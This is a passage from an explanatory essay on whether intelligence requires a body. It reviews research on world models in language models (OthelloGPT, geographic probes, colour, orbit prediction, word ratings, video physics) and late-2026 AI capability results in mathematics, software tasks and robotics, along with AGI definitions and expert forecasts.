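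To test whether the model used its internal representation of the board, researchers adjusted its activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the model continue. Its predictions changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Unchanged predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors. The method worked equally well for arrangements of discs that no legal game can produce, which could not have appeared in the model's training data.

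Later work mostly strengthened the result. The simplest probes had failed because they labelled discs as black or white, while the model represents them as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, a weighted sum of the model's activations gives the state of the board with more than 99 per cent accuracy, as Singh and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found representations of the board in seven language models, and Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, cite similar findings for models trained on chess.

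The model's method of working out the board is less impressive. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. One rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's whenever someone plays A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is blank. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. (Spiegel used a rule of this kind as evidence that language models take shortcuts.) One commenter replied that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a mass of local checks if it ran them all at once. The network can hardly avoid running many checks at once, because it has only eight layers in which to follow a game of up to 60 moves.

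The choice of training games also matters a great deal. Li's team also trained a model on about 110,000 championship games, and its preferred move was illegal about 5 per cent of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a championship-trained model accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another, although both openings led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced a small fraction of the model's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Experts play a narrow range of positions, so a model can predict their moves fairly well from common sequences of moves, while in random games it has little to use except the board. Cao and colleagues found that a model trained on random games followed the rules well but not perfectly, as the total probability it gave to illegal moves rose to about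 7 per cent during a game.

Othello is also an unusually easy world to learn from symbols, because a list of moves completely determines the board, whereas no description of a kitchen specifies where everything in it is.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark's maps come from ordinary text, which makes them more relevant to the physical world. They tested probes on nearly 40,000 places around the world, smaller sets of places in the United States and New York City, and the years when about 37,500 historical figures died. The table gives the share of the variation in location or date that the probes accounted for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

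| Llama-2 model | World | United States | New York City | Historical figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| 13 billion | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| 70 billion | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

Larger models did better on every set. The improvement was greatest for New York, where most of the places were schools, churches and car parks that people seldom write about.

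To check whether the probes were only learning a location for each country, the researchers left out one country at a time during fitting. The errors more than doubled but stayed well below those expected by chance. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance, so the model's activity seemed to contain some real geography.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of this requires a language model. He used static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. He averaged the vectors for the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the averages. The probes accounted for 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in location and 42 to 57 per cent of the variation in year of death. Vectors for whole Wikipedia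 entries, which can distinguish Paris in Texas from Paris in France, predicted dates about as well as the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.

Llama-2 remained clearly better on places. Barenholtz found that its advantage was mostly in choosing the right country or century, and that nothing he tested was good at ordering places within a country. But he did not analyse the American places, where even the smallest Llama-2 scored 0.80. Some of that score may come from identifying the state a place is in, so his objection could apply to states as well as countries.

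A mathematical account explains why such maps appear. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words occur near each other:

*P*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*) × *P*(*j*) × *C*(distance between *i* and *j*)

*P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) are the frequencies of the two words, and their product is how often they would appear together by chance. *C* is a correction that depends only on how far apart the things the words name are in space or time. The team proved that when text follows this pattern, the pattern determines how the word vectors are arranged. Months form a circle, because December is as close to January as June is to July, and years form a curved line. The team found the same shapes in large language models.

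The shapes largely remained when Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two months. The use of many other words also varies with the seasons, so "January" and "February" both appear near words like "snow" and still end up close together.

This supports Barenholtz's view that the maps come from associations between words. But those associations reflect geography, because people write about neighbouring towns together. As Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, a map of cities is at most an ingredient of a "world model", an internal representation that lets a system predict how its surroundings will change. For the question of whether a learner needs a body, that matters less than the fact that a model can learn a good deal of geography from text alone.

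### Colours

Colour is a harder test than location, because people rarely write down how similar two colours look, whereas Wikipedia often gives a city's coordinates. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the activity that colour words produced in text-only models with a standard three-dimensional colour space, in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The models arranged the colours in a similar way to the colour space, and the match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

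The correspondence was only partial, and some of it reflected how people use colour words in sentences. Bedny's group found a similar pattern in people born blind. According to Li and colleagues, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed in 2022 that language models could use examples in a prompt to connect words for colours and directions with a simple represented world. A model that has already learned how colours or directions relate to one another may therefore need only a few examples to connect that knowledge to something outside language.

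### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict its data almost perfectly without learning the structure behind it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation later explained that shape and could also be used to solve other problems. The paper tested whether a network that could predict planets' positions, as Kepler did, had also learned Newton's law.

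Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems with a score above 0.9999 on the scale used for the maps. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, supplying the correct answer for 1 per cent of the points. If the network had already represented masses and distances, it should have needed few examples, but the forces it predicted were badly wrong.

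Next they trained it on forces in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force depend on the two masses and the distance *r* between them:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

For one group of solar systems, the program instead found:

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁))

This formula leaves out distance. Four other groups each produced a different, equally meaningless formula. When the team gave a comparison system the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

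Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They assigned each board a random label, trained a model on a few labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to other games that led to the same board. Previous training on Othello moves made almost no difference to how often the model did this (0.70 out of 1, against 0.71 for an untrained model), and it made the model worse at telling different boards apart. The model tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, which it doesn't need to distinguish if its only task is to name a legal move. The result is therefore compatible with the Li team's finding that a model uses its representation of the board for the task it was trained on, but it shows that the model may not use that representation for anything else.

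The way the planetary network received its data contributed considerably to its failure. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own arbitrary symbol. The network therefore had to learn that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001, and it did so only roughly. In simpler one-dimensional tests, a network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map when the number of intervals doubled. Lengthening the network's internal lists of numbers soon stopped helping.

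Liu's team used ordinary coordinates instead, and added small random errors during training so that the network learned to recover from its own errors. When the network was given the last 100 positions, probes of its activity found the dimensions of the ellipse but only a rough version of the force. Probes found the force almost exactly when the network was given only the last two positions, which are enough to determine the next one in Newton's theory. The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force law.

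These experiments count against the idea that scaling prediction must eventually uncover the laws behind the data. They are weak evidence that intelligence needs a body, because presenting the data differently and shortening the model's memory helped, and neither requires a body.

### How models and people rate the same words

The most detailed comparison between what people and language models know about ordinary words is by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used two existing collections of ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500, and analysed about 4,400 words that appear in both. The ratings cover 18 features in three groups:

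- Seven features do not refer directly to the senses, such as how pleasant a word is, how exciting, and how easy to picture.
- Six concern the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. One of the six is sensation from inside the body.
- Five concern movement, such as how much people experience a flower through actions of the hand, the foot or the mouth.

The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini the same instructions, with one phrase changed. When they asked ChatGPT how much it experienced something through its senses, it answered that it had no body, so they asked instead how much "human beings" experience something that way.

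Agreement was strong for most of the non-sensory features. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the human average was 0.93 for pleasantness, but 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues compared each model with individual raters. The table gives the number of features on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with a person less than two people agreed with each other.

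| Model | Trained on | Non-sensory (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

They also compared how the words relate to each other. People rate pasta as more like noodles than like roses, even though pasta and roses both have a strong smell. On this measure, the OpenAI models' correlations with people were only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for non-sensory features, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the Google models, the correlations for the senses and for movement were both more than 0.2 lower than for non-sensory features.

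Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the features that people associate most strongly with sight, and the strength of that association accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in the improvement. For Gemini's improvement on PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent. The gains extended to touch, perhaps because a picture of something furry also indicates how it would feel.

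But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images, and neither company published enough detail to separate the causes. Xu's team also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. This suggests that better training on text can produce much of the same improvement.

The poor results for movement could mean that people have to move to acquire this knowledge, or only that they seldom write about which muscles they use or mention using a hand to pick up a cup. Ratings also measure knowledge only indirectly, since a model may have the relevant information but use the scale differently from people. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later experiment in which training a model on some of the human sensory and movement ratings substantially improved its ratings of other words.

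The main models in Xu's study date from 2023. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) took two psychological experiments in which people list the properties a word brings to mind, and repeated them with 21 newer models. For abstract words, people and models still differed consistently in how much their answers drew on the senses, feelings and social life. Larger models agreed better with people when they only had to give ratings, so part of the gap closes with size. More of it remains when models have to choose their own words.

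### When text is scarce

A model that knows too little about the physical world could learn from more text, from more sensory data such as images and video, or from acting in a world. Training on photographs only gives a model more data. Like the carried kittens in Held and Hein's experiment, the model still can't walk around the objects it is shown, so an improvement from images isn't evidence that it needs a body, though people often treat it as such.

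More text evidently helps with anything people write about, as the New York results show. Images may matter more to a learner with little text, such as a child. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023), by Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas, tested this by training networks on varying amounts of text, with and without matching pictures. The pictures made word learning more efficient, but almost only when there was little text, and the advantage sometimes disappeared once a network could also learn from the surrounding words. This fits the claim that sensory experience makes learning more efficient, at least for small amounts of text.

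The BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, added a section for images and text in 2024. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* reports that no entry in that section beat the organisers' baseline models, although entries in the text-only sections did. Current methods of combining images and text may be the problem, since children plainly learn something about words from what they see.

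Wai Keen Vong and colleagues have also run a small version of the experiment that participants proposed at Santa Fe. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), they trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with a transcript of what people said to him. The network learned to match many everyday words to pictures. Given a word and four images, it chose correctly about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It learned this without acting, but the child had chosen where to look, the problem Linda Smith raised about such recordings.

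### Do text and image models converge?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models trained on text and models trained on images might end up organising the world in the same way, because text and images both reflect it. They took about a thousand captioned pictures. For each one, they listed the ten most similar pictures according to an image model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to the listed pictures. The lists overlapped more when the language model was better at predicting text.

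The overlap was still small, with a best score of about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical lists and chance would give about 0.01. Huh's team said they did not know whether the gap between that score and 1 was noise or a real difference between the models.

Later tests have narrowed the claim. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), Sophie Wang, Phillip Isola and Brian Cheung found that telling a text-only model to imagine seeing something made its activity more like that of an image model, and telling it to imagine hearing something made its activity more like that of a sound model. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that some measures of similarity rise with network size even when there is no real similarity. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared,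 but text and image models still matched in which things they placed close together.

A text model may group dogs with wolves much as an image model does, but organize its concepts differently overall. If the stronger form of the hypothesis were true, enough text could eventually substitute for sight. The evidence for the weaker form suggests that text and images each still contribute something the other doesn't.

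### Watching objects fall

Babies look longer at events that seem impossible, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen. Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, gave machines a similar test in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). Their network, V-JEPA, had learned to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos by predicting a summary of each part rather than its exact pixels. The team showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, and measured which clip departed further from the network's predictions.

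V-JEPA, a model trained on video, picked out the physically impossible clip 98 per cent of the time on one standard test, though it did much less well on others. Networks that predicted pixels, and language models that could also take in video, scored closer to chance. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on a single week of video did better than guessing. V-JEPA had never pushed or dropped anything, so a learner can acquire at least some expectations about solid objects by watching.

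This success was limited to simple scenes. Florian Bordes and colleagues then built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (2025), with more complex and realistic scenes. Most of the models they tested performed at about chance, while people were nearly perfect.

Results on spatial reasoning improved over the same period but remained uneven. Zhongang Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Has GPT-5 Achieved Spatial Intelligence?* that OpenAI's GPT-5 was better than any earlier model at tasks such as imagining a scene from another viewpoint, but still worse than people at many of them. On the hardest tasks, the leading companies' models had no clear advantage over freely available ones. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, but visual perception still accounted for most of the leading models' errors on Humanity's First Exam, a November 2026 test of easy questions.

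Increasing a language model's size therefore improves some abilities more reliably than others. Larger models contain more information about where places are and match people's ratings of words more closely, but they do not reliably learn the law behind their data or gain the ability to recognize what is in a picture. In these experiments, changing the training data or method improved those last two abilities more than increasing size did.

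### Watching and acting

None of the systems in these experiments had a body, so the results cannot show how much one would add. They do show that several failures that seem to come from lacking a body can be fixed without one. The fix was video for V-JEPA and a better way of reading coordinates for Liu's network.

Acting is a separate remedy that does not always involve a body. Ma and Narayanan cite language models that improved when they could use software tools and receive the results.

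An experiment modeled on the kitten carousel could test whether acting through a body adds anything that watching does not. One network would control a robot with a camera, and an identical network would receive the same video and a record of every movement but control nothing. Both would then answer the same questions about unfamiliar objects. If they did equally well, receiving the information would have been enough. If the first did better, its advantage would have to come from choosing its own movements, for example by turning over a box when it could not predict what was underneath.

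## What systems without bodies can do in late 2026

Most of the networks in those experiments were small or are now several years old. The leading AI systems at the end of 2026 can do far more. They still have no bodies, but they write and run programs, search the web and act on the results.

### Mathematics

Mathematics was on Turing's 1948 list of subjects for a brain more or less without a body, and it has produced the clearest results. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's language model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, describes it as the most famous unsolved problem in the subject. It concerns the zeta function, which for any *s* greater than 1 is the sum:

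ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis states that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains why this matters for prime numbers: it gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to *x* can stray from its expected value. For *x* above 2,657, the error in the usual estimate must be less than:

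√*x* × ln(*x*) / 8π

The estimate for the number of primes up to a million is 78,628, and the true number is 78,498. The error of 130 is within the formula's limit of about 550. Anyone with a computer can check a single value of *x* this way, but showing that the formula holds for every *x* requires a proof.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published in August 2026, describes an earlier attempt in which an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a long-standing result about how many of the zeros satisfy it.

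Alpöge published the November proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones. A day later, the volunteers and researchers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib.
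2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can never accept a false one, provided that set theory itself is sound.

The proof is therefore correct, though it may be years before anyone can explain it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

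Claude's share of the work is harder to determine. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. One could object that the judgement came from someone with a body. But Torres also cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who compares these months of expert guidance with the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

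In September, OpenAI's internal model also proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Rumours about the proof's origins had circulated among mathematicians, and OpenAI denied them. The model had no physical experience of fluids, but the problem was about the equations, which can be written down in full.

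OpenAI's models also settled how fast a computer can multiply matrices (grids of numbers). The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ steps for two *n*-by-*n* matrices, because each of the *n*² entries in the answer needs *n* multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen multiplied two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his trick repeatedly to larger matrices lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Decades of further work lowered it to about 2.37. According to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October and a proof in November that no method can have a lower exponent. For matrices with 1,000 rows, *n*³ is a billion and *n*^(9/4) is about 5.6 million, although the true number of steps also includes a constant factor that may be very large.

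Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the model cannot have found the answer in human writing, even though it learned its mathematics from that writing.

### Software tasks that take a person days

A proof shows what a system can do at its best, perhaps after many failures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure what they can do more routinely. It gives them tasks, mostly in software, and compares their success with the time that skilled people need. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

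chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

- *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task.
- *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.
- *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, meaning they could complete tasks that would take a person about that long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with answers that can be checked. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. A model may finish a task much sooner than a person would.

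The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. When METR introduced an earlier set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

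Increasing task length by the same factor can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

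### Research inside the laboratories

OpenAI has measured its agents on its own researchers' work. In September 2026 it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

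In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. This work also takes a lot of computation. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports bills of up to $23,000 a day.

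In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks are misleading because AI handles much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than METR's results suggest. His ratios imply that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while an extrapolation from METR's results gives 26.7 hours. A model that completes half of METR's 27-hour tasks might be expected to complete nearly all three-hour tasks.

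Part of that difference comes from comparing the best models on the extrapolated curve with the models the companies were using. When Naam matches the models, the extrapolation is 33 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133 times. Naam thinks the gap remains because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. For example, a researcher who asks for a faster training run may not mention that another team needs the old version until Friday. Some tasks in the companies' records may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

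### Where the systems fall short

METR's newer tests include work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations clearly useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office and that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models in the title, from Anthropic and OpenAI, which topped Epoch's general index of AI ability.

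Even the best models still get some questions wrong that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a Google team tested 18 models on 544 such questions, built from questions that some model had previously got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when the team required them to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question.

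Small error rates add up quickly. A model that was right 97 per cent of the time, with errors that struck at random, would get five tries in a row right with a probability of:

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

A day's office work contains hundreds of small steps, so a reliable clerk needs much less than a 3 per cent chance of an uncorrected error at each one. At 3 per cent, a job of a hundred steps would be free of errors only about one time in twenty.

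Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers on the Google exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. If a model misreads which of two lines is longer, more reasoning is unlikely to correct the answer. Better training on images might be enough to fix the mistake, because the lengths can be seen in the picture, unlike the weight of a sealed parcel in a photograph. These are errors of vision, and people born blind show that general intelligence does not depend on sight.

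None of these tests measures how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar, which is how Chollet defines intelligence. A system could prove the Riemann hypothesis after reading more mathematics than any person ever has and still be slow to learn unfamiliar things. Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is meant to measure this speed. It uses small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal and the rules by acting. The score compares how many actions a machine and a person need.

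### What this record tests

The mathematical results show that expert-level abstract reasoning does not require a body. Claude and OpenAI's models have never had bodies, yet they solved problems that expert mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. They have this ability even if they gained it by borrowing from people with bodies. Those who believe a body is necessary can still argue that the models reason without understanding, but if a machine can settle the exponent of matrix multiplication that way, expert work does not require understanding in that sense.

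This is weaker evidence against the embodied view than it might seem. Chalmers chose a proof about prime numbers as the kind of thought that a mind without senses could most plausibly have. People who think a body matters for everyday judgement had little reason to expect it to matter for number theory.

The failures are therefore more informative about their view. Most of them occur on tasks with no physical content, such as scoring a philosophical argument or writing code that serves a model. If scaling never fixed such failures, they would count against the physical-skill claim. Damasio's patients reasoned well but made poor decisions without their bodily signals, which suggests that decision-making is the ability that might suffer.

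A more ordinary explanation is that developers improve models by trial and error on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as it can in Lean, and this is much harder where success is vague or slow to appear. For example, it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. This explanation fits most of the record, but OpenAI's agents usually fail at the code that serves models, even though a computer can test at least some of it.

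If the trouble is feedback, models without bodies should get better at judgement when people find better ways to mark it, but if the trouble is the missing body, improvement should stall. OpenAI's agents doubled their success on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October. This is some evidence against a stall, but OpenAI's figures do not show how much of the gain came from tasks that require judgement.

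The record is much weaker evidence that scaling was responsible. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before they answer, which is a change of method as well as an increase in computation. Today's systems also have software tools and have practised in environments that respond to their actions. Lean is one such environment, because it accepts or rejects each step a model proposes. These systems have no bodies, but they interact with something, so their success fits Ma and Narayanan's view at least as well as the idea that scaling is enough.

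An attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic described in August failed, and Alpöge's succeeded by November. The difference could be due to the model, the amount of computation, months of guidance from a specialist or the choice of where to start. It is hard to tell which of these mattered because nobody has published a comparison that changes only one of them.

AI systems are now also changing the methods used to build them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR found that the abilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that most of the speedup probably came from AI doing research. If a model invents a better way to train its successor, the successor's gains do not come from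 scaling alone, but they are still evidence against the claim that a body is necessary.

### Definitions with and without physical work

Whether these systems are close to human-level intelligence depends partly on whether the definition includes physical work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. It divides these abilities into ten equally weighted areas, including mathematics, reasoning, long-term memory, vision and hearing, and leaves out physical skill. On its scale, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60.

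OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Other definitions cover all such work, or every task that people do.

A system might run the office of a care home perfectly, planning the shifts, noticing that two medicines should not go together, writing to a worried daughter and advising a nurse about a wound from a photograph, yet be unable to turn a patient over in bed. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would not count that inability against it. However good its judgement became, the system would still fail a definition that includes all economically valuable work, unless someone connected it to a capable robot.

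Under OpenAI's definition, the result depends on how one measures work. Suppose physical tasks took up 55 per cent of working hours but earned 45 per cent of wages. A system that did all other tasks would do less than half the work measured by hours, but more than half measured by wages.

A system's inability to lift a patient is weak evidence about how well it thinks, so a cognitive definition such as Hendrycks and colleagues' is more useful for deciding whether a mind needs a body. Under that kind of definition, the obstacles in late 2026 are unreliable vision, weak judgement and inconsistent work.

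### What experts expect

Experts' opinions are weaker evidence than results, since experts have often been too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people in the field. In it, 76 per cent said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence.

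The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, seems to reach the opposite conclusion in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

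The AAAI asked survey respondents whether one method would ever be enough, while the AI Futures Project estimated when certain abilities would arrive by any method. Someone who expects researchers or AI systems to invent better training methods next year could agree with both groups. The survey came before nearly all the results described here, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

Forecasters have quickly changed their predictions. Before this update, even the forecaster who expected automated AI researchers soonest gave only a 50% chance that they would arrive before 2029. The main new evidence was METR's estimate for Anthropic, but Naam points out that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling parts, so outsiders cannot check them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates from the same report that superintelligence could arrive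 within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. Naam thinks such forecasts predict progress far too early, because success on real tasks inside OpenAI has grown much more slowly than benchmark scores.

The wording of a question can also change the answers by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Respondents may have pictured a computer when they read "task" and a plumber or a nurse when they read "occupation".

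The AAAI's question did not mention bodies either. Some of the 76 per cent may have thought current systems need a body, and others that they need a lasting memory or a better way to learn, but the percentage combines them all.

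## What happens when large models are given robot bodies

A machine that passed every cognitive test would still need hands to work as a plumber or a nurse, and robot hands have proved hard to control. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer good at draughts or intelligence tests, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined seeing and moving over a very long time, while abstract reasoning is recent. People therefore notice the effort of long division but not the much greater processing needed to catch a ball. Brooks used a similar evolutionary timeline to argue that reasoning must be the simpler problem.

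Connecting large models to robots is one way to test whether movement is the foundation of intelligence or just a difficult skill, which the paradox leaves open. If a model that learned without a body can control one after little extra training, the body is mostly an output device. If the model first needs a vast record of movements, bodies supply something that text and pictures leave out. If practice with a robot makes the model better at reading contracts and solving equations, having a body contributes to general intelligence. More than one of these could be true. A model might also need a huge number of examples to learn to tie a lace without improving at anything else, as we would expect if movement is just a difficult skill.

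### From camera image to motor command

Google's SayCan, from 2022, was an early attempt to connect a language model to a robot. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like fetching a rag, and separate software worked out the movements. Working out the movements turned out to be harder than planning the steps.

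In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, a network that takes images and instructions and outputs robot movements. The team started with a model that already handled text and pictures, and trained it further on 130,000 demonstrations by robots. It works in a loop:

1. A camera takes a picture, and the network divides it into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers.
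2. The network turns the instruction, such as moving a banana to the number 3, into lists of the same kind.
3. It processes the picture and the words together and outputs a series of tokens, as a chatbot does, except that these tokens stand for movements. They specify how far to move the gripper in each of three directions, how far to rotate it about each of three axes, how wide to open it, and whether to stop.
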